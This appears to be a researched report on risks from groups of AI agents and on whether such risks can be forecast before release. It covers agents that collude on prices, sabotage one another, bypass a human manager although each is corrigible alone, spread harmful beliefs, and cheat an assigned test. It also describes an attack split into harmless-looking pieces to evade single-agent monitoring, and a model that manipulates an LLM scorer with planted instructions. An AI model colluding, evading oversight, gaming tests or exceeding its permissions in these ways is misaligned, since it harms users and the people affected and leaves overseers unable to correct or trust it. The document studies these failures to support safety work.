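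This is much weaker evidence of a group capability. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained efforts, and the institute does not report that the agents together achieved anything one could not have done alone. UK AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), mainly examines why Mythos 5 attacked real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models.

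The case suggests that improvised cooperation is not unique to OpenAI's models. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents to work together in a similar way, which would give both incidents a common cause. If Anthropic doesn't, agents may be learning to seek each other out because it helps them finish difficult tasks, which he would find more worrying.

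## Group behaviour that is dangerous without any new ability

In the July 2026 incident, agents probably did things together that none of them could have done alone. But a group can also become dangerous without gaining any ability, because the presence of other agents changes what each member tends to do. For example, a shop that joins its rivals in keeping prices high could always have set a high price, but it had no reason to while they were undercutting it.

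This makes risk harder to anticipate because a model's propensities depend on its situation, which includes other agents. A developer can correctly measure how a model behaves alone and still be wrong about how ten copies will behave together. So developers can't dismiss worries about a group by showing that it has no skill its members lack. Such cases don't support the first premise of the argument for concern, though, because that premise is about capabilities.

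### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers offer the same product and the cheapest one gets the sale. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down almost to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public list of offers, so banning private messages would not have stopped them from coordinating.

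Anthropic does not report how often this happened, but *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives frequencies for a similar game. Three sellers with a unit cost of 10 set prices for ten rounds and could message one another. The researchers counted a run as collusion if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more. Collusion occurred in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the agents were also advised to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they were given a patient, reward-seeking persona as well. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

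In another experiment, three agents shared a processor that was cheap for only 20 hours, and each needed ten. An agent that finished a stage of its work could promote another agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent promoted the third, sometimes explaining that it wanted an ally. When promotion was free, these two tended to use up the cheap hours, so the second agent could not finish. A fee of $80 made the alliance temporary and reduced the number of failures.

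Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on single agents cannot prevent such behaviour by themselves. One reason is that each action may be unobjectionable on its own. A filter that checks only one seller's price, for example, cannot detect harm that is visible only in comparison with other sellers' prices. Incentives also matter, since agents sometimes kept to a profitable strategy despite instructions to be fair or not to collude. But an instruction in a prompt is a weak safeguard, so its failure is little evidence of what better training could achieve.

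### Deferring to the majority and to experts

Agents can also worsen a group's results while trying to be helpful. Huang and colleagues asked a group of agents to judge a false news story. Seven relied on popular outlets, three checked specialist sources, and another summarised the evidence and gave a verdict, which was wrong in six of ten runs.

In a similar test, a moderator had to choose between two repairs for a faulty phone, and it seems to have followed the majority whether or not the majority was right. When the moderator began with the right repair but seven of ten agents supported the wrong one, it had always switched by the final round. When it began with the wrong repair and seven of ten supported the right one, it switched in 75 per cent of runs.

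The clearest result came from a chain of five agents that planned a patient's treatment. The second agent recommended the correct plan, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the later agents were not told the doctor's status. It was wrong in all ten when their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be mistaken. But the fourth agent, assigned to audit the plan, was only allowed to check for problems such as allergies and dosage errors. A single agent given the same description might also have deferred to the doctor, so the error may not be entirely due to the group.

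One experiment tested for a new group ability and found none. An agent had to send a secret number to a partner past a third agent that blocked anything numerical. The pair never invented a code in ten runs of ten rounds each. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a weak model by 2026 standards, so stronger agents might succeed.

### When copies make the same mistake

Copies of one model in the same situation often make the same choice, while people often choose differently. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title.

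These coincidences are harmless, but the same tendency can overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, without giving them a way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

Correlation can make a rare mistake much more dangerous without making it more common. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of doing something harmful in a certain situation. If the agents are independent, about ten will do it, and there is practically no chance that half will. If they always choose alike, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will and a 1 per cent chance that all will. The average is the same in both cases, so a test that measures only the average can't distinguish them. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary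 use to vary more than its test agents, though, because they will have different histories and will not all be the same model.

Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks developers underestimate this risk. Many safety arguments rely on evidence that current models have no hidden goal that they pursue everywhere. But a large group could still turn harmful suddenly if something in a shared environment, such as a company's code or a popular website, affected every copy of a model in the same way. Anderson therefore recommends using models from a different family to monitor agents.

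Harmful beliefs can also spread between agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one of six coding agents a belief and instructions to spread it, refined over many rounds to make the belief more infectious. The other agents sometimes took up the belief and wrote it into their memory files. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not those based on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than benign ones, such as a devotion to whales.

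A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune. Warnings worked less well against collusion, perhaps because a seller profits from colluding, while a coding agent gains nothing by adopting a strange belief. Papadopoulos and colleagues think the threat is real but limited for now.

Mistakes can spread among agents without anyone planning it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) points out that an early agent in the July incident shared its wrong idea of how the test was scored, and later agents accepted it. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to persuade.

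### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of a model worked on the same server. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others were there. Anthropic ran the four-hour experiment 120 times for each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They locked rivals out, shut down rivals' programs and disguised their own work. The models differed mainly in how the conflict ended. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled. With Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models, most were settled within two hours, and 98 per cent of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many successful runs, agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

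Runs that end in a truce can still involve conflict. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent won by force and later reversed what it had done. In others, the agents held a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

The agents already had the skills for all this, but an agent working alone has no rival to lock out, so a single-agent evaluation would reveal the behaviour only if the testers thought to simulate one. Training can also change such behaviour quickly. Anderson describes Claude agents that lied and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training for business and for resistance to hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Opus 4.8.

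### Organisations that act worse than one agent

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether agents with a common employer correct one another's ethical lapses. They used 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution was harmful. Ten were consulting projects based on real cases brought by US regulators. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which patients to treat for sepsis.

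With Opus 4.1, organisations did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters scored consulting proposals without knowing which system had written each one. On average, they gave single agents 0.72 out of 1 for ethics and organisations 0.38. Single agents refused more often, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the gap on the automatic ethics score.

Dividing the work seems to have contributed. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider them. Agents also stopped emailing colleagues who objected. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although its own plan had been more balanced.

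A newer model closed most of the gap, but not on every task:

| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Shen and colleagues found little or no gap with two GPT models, although one of the models already scored low on its own. So organisations don't always behave worse than their members. But the news task shows that agents that behave well alone can still behave badly as an organisation.

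### Corrigible alone but not together

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows mathematically that two agents that are each corrigible alone can stop being corrigible when they are together.

In their example, agents A and B each control an advert. Each can launch it without permission, ask a human manager, or scrap it. If both adverts run, A's gets 40 per cent of the budget and B's gets 60 per cent. Each agent expects its own advert to make a profit of 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, but is unsure about both. The manager knows the true figures but makes mistakes, approving a lone advert that would lose 1 unit about 27 per cent of the time. The table gives the profit that each agent expects, with A's estimate first:

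| | B launches | B asks | B scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| A asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| A scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If B scraps its advert, A does best by asking (0.49 against 0.48), and the same is true for B if A scraps. Each agent is therefore corrigible on its own. But if both ask, A can do slightly better by launching instead (0.41 against 0.39). B then prefers to launch too (0.10 against 0.03), and once B launches, A has no reason to return to asking. The only stable outcome is that both bypass the manager, because if either asks, the manager may approve only the other's advert.

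This does not happen if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, because the other agent then contributes the same amount whether the first one asks or acts. But even a small departure from addition can matter. With the same uncertainty and the same manager, an agent asks first if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so one that expects 0.4 will ask. If acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 when the other agent acts, and it no longer asks.

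The result was proved for idealised agents rather than observed in real ones, and the margins in the example are small. It also depends on the manager's mistakes, because asking would never be worse than acting if both agents believed that the manager always chose the best option. Still, the proof shows that even perfect tests of each agent's willingness to accept correction are not enough.

### Group goals and ambition

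A group goal is one that we ascribe to a group because doing so predicts its behaviour. No member needs to have the goal, and the group doesn't need a mind. If we treat colluding sellers as one firm that wants high prices, we might predict that they will retaliate against a newcomer who charges less. If they ignore the newcomer, we should doubt that the group has this goal. The agents that flooded the job queue had no group goal of blocking it, because they would presumably have stopped if their jobs had gone through.

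Anderson argues that groups of agents that escape human control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they started from, for three reasons:

- Formation: an agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources and is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others.
- Drift: if members occasionally acquire new goals, the ambitious ones give them more reason to seek influence, and so may spread further.
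- Selection: when people shut groups down, the most persistent and secretive ones survive, and Anderson expects these to be more ambitious.

Anderson acknowledges that the July incident provides mixed evidence. The agents looked for help mainly when they were stuck, which fits the first reason. But they were stuck on an assigned test, and the group kept to the modest goal of passing it. Anderson replies that as agents improve, only the most ambitious goals will leave them stuck. Nobody knows whether each attempt to spread an ambitious goal is more likely to succeed than an attempt to spread a modest one. The finding that harmful beliefs spread less well than benign ones gives some reason to doubt it, although a harmful belief is not necessarily an ambitious one.

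Selection is a plausible explanation for the agents' persistence, since they re-established contact after OpenAI erased their first message board. It explains ambition less well, because a group can be very hard to get rid of without having ambitious goals.

### How much economics and social science already predict

A sceptic could say that none of this should surprise anyone. Economists have long known that sellers who meet repeatedly may collude without an agreement. Suppose three sellers with a cost of 10 all charge 15 and share the sales equally, so that each earns about 1.67 per round. If one cuts its price to 14.99, it takes all the sales and earns 4.99 in that round, but it earns nothing afterwards if the others start a price war. Over three rounds, it would have earned slightly more by staying at 15. Psychologists have also studied conformity, obedience and the way people in groups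 leave responsibility to others. An overloaded queue is a familiar problem with shared resources.

Some of these theories even give accurate numbers. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of 50 agents that repeatedly chose between two opinions after learning what the others thought. A formula from the physics of magnets described the choices well:

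probability of choosing the first opinion = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the agent's own bias. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 6 per cent of the time. The group can then stay stuck on an opinion that its members would not otherwise favour. The formula correctly distinguished cases where groups got stuck from cases where they recovered, and it predicted roughly how many stubborn agents were needed to switch a group's opinion.

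The sceptic is therefore largely right about the kinds of behaviour to expect, and developers have little excuse for not testing for collusion, conformity and conflict. But they cannot predict from theory alone how often these will occur. In economic theory, sellers who interact repeatedly may either compete or collude, and Huang and colleagues saw both under the same instructions. De Marzo and colleagues had to measure β and h for each model and each pair of opinions. On one question, groups based on Gemma 3 27B could get stuck, while groups based on Llama 3.1 8B always recovered.

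Agents can also differ from people in ways that make theories of human behaviour misleading. A theory of self-interested individuals predicts free-riding in a group of more than a thousand strangers, but the investigators of the July incident saw almost none.

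## Whether group capabilities can be forecast before release

Economics and social science suggest which kinds of group behaviour to look for. Before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know what groups of its agents will be able to do, and nearly all the available evidence comes from testing one agent at a time. That evidence is enough only if safety carries over from members to groups:

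If no member of a group has a dangerous capability, the group does not have it either.

Developers rarely state this premise, but a decision to release a model on the strength of single-agent evaluations depends on it.

### When safety carries over

A group of agents can have a capability that none of its members has alone. Suppose a lock opens with an eight-digit code, and two agents each know four of the digits. Neither can open the lock alone, but they can open it together after one sends its digits to the other in a single message. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about good behaviour, arguing that "alignment of parts does not entail alignment of the whole". It defines an "emergent systemic risk" as a group property that arises from interaction, makes the system less safe, and cannot be observed in tests of single models. Because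 this definition covers only risks that single-model tests miss, it doesn't show how common those risks are.

Anderson cites a cyber-espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude. The hackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that the pieces were parts of an attack. Claude presumably had the necessary skills already, so this is not good evidence of a new group capability. It is evidence that safeguards for single agents can fail when the work is spread across several. According to Anderson, every current monitoring method he knows of examines agents one by one, and researchers have shown that this fails when someone splits up a harmful task.

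Tests of a single agent can fail to rule out danger from a group even if the agents never interact. If each of N agents has a probability p of doing something dangerous, the probability that at least one does it is at most N × p, whether or not their behaviour is correlated. A developer who sees no dangerous behaviour in 1,000 independent tests of one agent can be about 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.3 per cent. The upper limit is then 0.9 per cent for three agents, but 360 per cent for 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board in July 2026. A limit above 100 per cent is uninformative, and lowering it to 1 per cent would take about 360,000 tests with no dangerous behaviour. If the agents communicate, N × p is no longer an upper limit, because they can pool partial results.

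Testing the members individually is still nearly enough when there are only a few agents and somebody has verified that they are separate, or when the group's combined permissions don't allow the harmful action. The developer has to check the combined permissions, because an agent that can read customer records and an agent that can post on the internet may each look safe even if together they could publish those records.

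A safe result from testing one agent also carries over fairly well to a group if that agent had everything the group will have, including all its tools, information and computing time. This inference is most reliable for tasks that are hard to divide, and it would have failed on the formal proof that Wang and colleagues set. Finally, the members may be too weak for organisation to help. The expert design that greatly improved GPT-5's score on investors' transactions barely changed GPT-4o's.

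### Trial runs and transfer tests

The most direct way to find out what a group of agents can do is to run them together in a safe environment and observe them. Hammond and colleagues recommend such trials, and suggest using simulated economies and worlds modelled on online role-playing games. A positive result is strong evidence of a capability, because a group that breaks into a realistic test server could probably break into a real one.

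A negative result is much weaker evidence. The ability may appear only in longer runs or larger groups, just as the later stages of hide-and-seek appeared only with enough computing power. But a developer can't test only the largest group it can run and assume that smaller ones are safer, since Wang and colleagues' single team of 100 did worse than ten separate teams of ten.

Agents may also behave differently in a trial because they believe they are being tested. An agent that concludes its targets are not real, as Mythos 5 often did, may act more recklessly than it would in use, or more carefully if training has rewarded good behaviour in tests. Trials also need to be isolated from outside systems, since the attack on Hugging Face took place during a capability test.

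Test results can also depend on who else takes part. Hammond and colleagues trained the small model Llama 2 7B Chat on 120 invented documents that mentioned how to manipulate language models with planted instructions. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases, and obtained scores of 1,000 on a scale meant to stop at 10. When told that people would score them, it never tried. The model is very weak by current standards, but a test with only human judges would have missed the behaviour.

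Transfer tests, which Baker and colleagues proposed in 2019 and tried on the hide-and-seek agents, are a sensible way to look for individual emergent skills. But the tester has to guess which skills to look for, and even a good guess can fail, as it did with the shelter-building task. Transfer tests also can't reveal group capabilities, because they take agents out of the group.

### Comparing a group with its members

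Some researchers have tried to define emergence precisely enough for a computer to detect it. According to Hammond and colleagues, one approach is to choose a behaviour in advance, such as flocking in simulated birds, and measure how strongly a group shows it. This works only for behaviours somebody has already thought of. The more ambitious approach is to describe everything the agents could do side by side without influencing one another, then describe what they do when they interact, and look for what the interaction added.

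These descriptions quickly become enormous. Ten agents with ten possible actions each can act in ten billion combinations at every step. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues judged that nobody had yet convincingly shown such methods to be useful in practice, and called for approximations that need less computation.

Wang and colleagues' comparison between teams and the same number of agents working separately can serve as one. It uses a score instead of the full descriptions, so it can show how much interaction helped on a chosen task but can't reveal an ability that no one thought to score.

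Measures of information, such as the synergy that Riedl found in groups of number-guessing agents, can detect coordination without a list of behaviours. But they require a record of the group at work, so they can't predict coordination in a group that nobody has run. They also can't distinguish harmful coordination from ordinary coordination. Large groups are harder to measure. Thirty agents that each choose between two options have more than a billion possible combinations of choices, so in practice researchers have to study pairs or small subsets, and may miss a pattern that involves the whole group.

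Such measures might be more useful as an alarm for hidden communication. Agents that are supposed to be separate should reveal little about one another, beyond what would be expected from copies of one model with similar tasks. Bisconti and colleagues list unexplained shared information between apparently unrelated messages as a sign that agents have developed a hidden channel. The alarm would go off only after the agents had started to communicate, but this could still happen during testing, before release.

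### Working up from the rules of interaction

Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, object that watching a group shows what happened without showing what caused it. They propose to study the local rules by which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. These include who can send messages to whom, what each agent can see and how soon, whether agents act in turn or all at once, and what they remember. Their method has five stages:

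1. Choose a risk from a list of known ones, such as collusion.
2. Write down a set of local rules that might be enough to produce it.
3. Build a group that follows those rules, see whether the behaviour appears, and vary the rules one at a time.
4. Use the same set-up to test changes that might prevent it.
5. Compare the results with records of agents in real use.

The third stage takes its standard from the social scientist Joshua Epstein, who held that nobody has explained a social pattern until they have produced it in a simulation. As a demonstration, Pierucci and colleagues built a small social network in which agents read a shared news feed. They wanted to know why agents converge on the same stories, so they separately varied the number of likes shown on a story and its position in the feed. If the visible likes were responsible, a designer could hide them. Designers choose most rules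 like these when they build a system, which makes the approach attractive for prevention.

Knowing the rule can also help a developer predict how groups too large to test will behave. Bisconti and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, how long an error takes to reach half the agents. Suppose trials with 100 agents show that the number holding an error doubles every round. Starting from one agent, the error reaches half of them in six rounds. If the rule stays the same, it will reach half of 1,000 agents in nine, so a reviewer has only three more rounds to notice the error in the larger group. De Marzo and colleagues' formula for conformity shows that such predictions can work for real models, once somebody has measured how strongly each model conforms.

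The same rule may not apply in a larger group or to the next model, which may work with others quite differently, as in Anthropic's game-building experiment. The method finds conditions that are enough to cause a behaviour, but other conditions may cause it too. Most importantly for forecasting, the first stage starts from risks that are already on a list. Pierucci and colleagues regard checking simulations against reality as the central unsolved problem, and Bisconti and colleagues have not yet tested their measures in experiments. The result can be unpredictable even when the local rules are perfectly known, as with rule 30. So far this work is better suited to explaining tendencies such as herding and collusion than to discovering what a group could do if it tried.

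### Cost, realism and access

Testing groups takes a lot of computing time, mainly because there are so many groups to test. Five models can be combined into a group of ten agents in 1,001 ways, and testers can also vary the tools, the instructions and which agents may talk to each other. Long runs add to the computing time. A single trial with 1,200 agents working for five days would take 144,000 agent-hours, and one trial isn't enough to find rare events.

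Test worlds are also simpler than the places where agents work. Hammond and colleagues doubt that it is easy to build one realistic enough for its lessons to apply outside it. Anderson suggests that this simplicity may partly explain the mild results of the *Mind Viruses* experiments, where a short warning stopped harmful beliefs from spreading. The researchers had to choose which beliefs to plant, and those may not resemble the ideas that would arise and spread among agents on their own.

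Hammond and colleagues note that some methods need information about deployed agents that their owners don't share with outside researchers or other developers. A bigger budget would not solve this problem. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations by how much governance the agents have in common, which helps show how serious the problem is. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, and agree on rules. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

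An organisation that controls every agent can in principle test the whole system before using it. In a marketplace, it would need the other members to join the trial. On the open internet, the relevant group forms only after release, and its membership keeps changing. The July 2026 incident is discouraging because it began in the easiest of these situations. OpenAI owned every agent and could read all their messages, but did not foresee the attack.

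### What the warnings predicted

In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues warned that agents might combine, deliberately or not, and gain dangerous abilities or goals that none of them had separately. They had no real case to cite, and their chapter on emergent agency is their only risk chapter without a case study.

Eighteen months later, Anderson counted three prominent incidents involving several agents: the GTG-1002 campaign, the attack on Hugging Face and the UK AISI test. "None of this was unanticipated," he wrote, citing Hammond and colleagues and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a paper that had warned of rogue swarms and of attacks split into harmless-looking parts.

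The warnings deserve some credit, but less than this suggests. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published Hammond and colleagues' report, so the foundation is partly assessing its own work. Of the three incidents, only the attack on Hugging Face provides strong evidence of a capability that no member of the group had. In the UK AISI test, one agent working alone caused most of the harm, and in the GTG-1002 campaign, people designed the division of labour.

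Predicting a type of event is also easier than predicting its timing, size or form. Hammond and colleagues described three ways in which groups fail and seven factors that make failure more likely, but gave no dates or probabilities. A list that broad has a good chance of covering whatever happens next, and without dates it can't be shown to be wrong at any given time. Nobody seems to have counted the warnings that haven't come true.

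The published warnings that Anderson cites could hardly be checked for timing or scale, because none gave a year or a number of agents. No one described a message board in a software store, or volunteers who gave up their own tasks.

A forecast of the type alone can still be enough to act on. The warnings of 2025 were specific enough to justify running a monitor on any large test and checking whether supposedly separate agents could reach one another. OpenAI had a monitor but did not use it on these tests. Developers could not have used the warnings to decide how many agents to include in a trial or whether a given model was safe to release.

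Anderson has since made some predictions that others can check. If developers start to reward each agent according to how much it seems to have contributed to a group's work, he expects agents to exaggerate their contributions and to disguise their methods so that others can't claim the credit. He also expects that adding another model to penalise this behaviour would teach agents to hide it better. These are still forecasts of the type of behaviour, but he specified the condition under which it should appear, and he published them before anyone had reported it.

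### How 272 experts ranked the risk

Shortly before the 2026 incidents, experts did not regard multi-agent risk as one of the most urgent problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025 about 24 risks over the following five years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The survey's "multi-agent risks" included conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses.

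The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risk was not among them, nor was it among the five that experts most often named in their top three concerns, where weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent. Of the 272 experts, 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risk, more than for most of the other risks, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain its absence from both lists.

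Even assuming sensible precautions, the experts still gave each of the 24 at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that the participants were specialists in AI risk rather than proven forecasters, and that such specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

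The ranking doesn't reliably show what experts thought about group capabilities in particular, because its categories overlap. An expert who feared that a thousand agents might attack a company could reasonably have counted this under dangerous capabilities or cyberattacks. One participant called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". Another worried less about a single powerful system than about many agents that coordinate faster than people can intervene. A third imagined 100 or 200 linked agents on three continents and asked who could audit them. The group that formed the following July was at least six times as large, though it belonged to one company.

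The experts also disagreed about who should deal with the problem. One wanted to hold infrastructure providers highly responsible, because messages between agents pass through their services and they could require proper authentication. Saeri and colleagues think more data won't settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much blame people assign to a distant cause.

### What developers test and what officials advise

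Developers usually publish a system card describing how they tested a new model. When Anderson reviewed the state of testing in August 2026, the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 included some basic tests of what groups of agents can do. The only other evaluation of interacting agents in any system card was Vending-Bench Arena, the simulated business competition in which Claude agents had lied and formed cartels.

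Vending-Bench Arena has helped expose such behaviour, but its agents compete to make money, so it mainly shows how they treat rivals. It wouldn't show whether the same agents could find more software flaws together than separately, or keep a project going after some of them had stopped.

Technical difficulty is only part of the reason for the gap. For research, Anthropic has run forums of 45 agents and building projects with 80, so at least one developer could run similar trials before a release. Anderson thinks single-agent tests might bring out the same worrying behaviour, but could not show how a group would develop or what it could do. He considers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report thoughtful, but thinks it underestimates how widely a failure could spread among copies of a model.

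Official advice has begun to address groups of agents. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, which found that interactions between agents introduce further risks. Their list of possible failures includes groups acquiring abilities that no member has and no one authorised. They advise an organisation to identify which of the three kinds of governance applies to its system, choose matching controls, and decide whether to deploy the system. They say it should then keep supervising the agents and recognise the limits of its control.

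This advice doesn't assume that anyone can forecast everything before release. Reid and colleagues name the evaluation of multi-agent systems as one of the gaps that must be closed for other controls to work, and warn that some oversight methods rely on features of current models that may not last. Their report is guidance rather than regulation, makes no policy recommendations, and doesn't commit the Australian government to any action. It identifies which organisations are in a position to act on each risk, though for some risks there are none.
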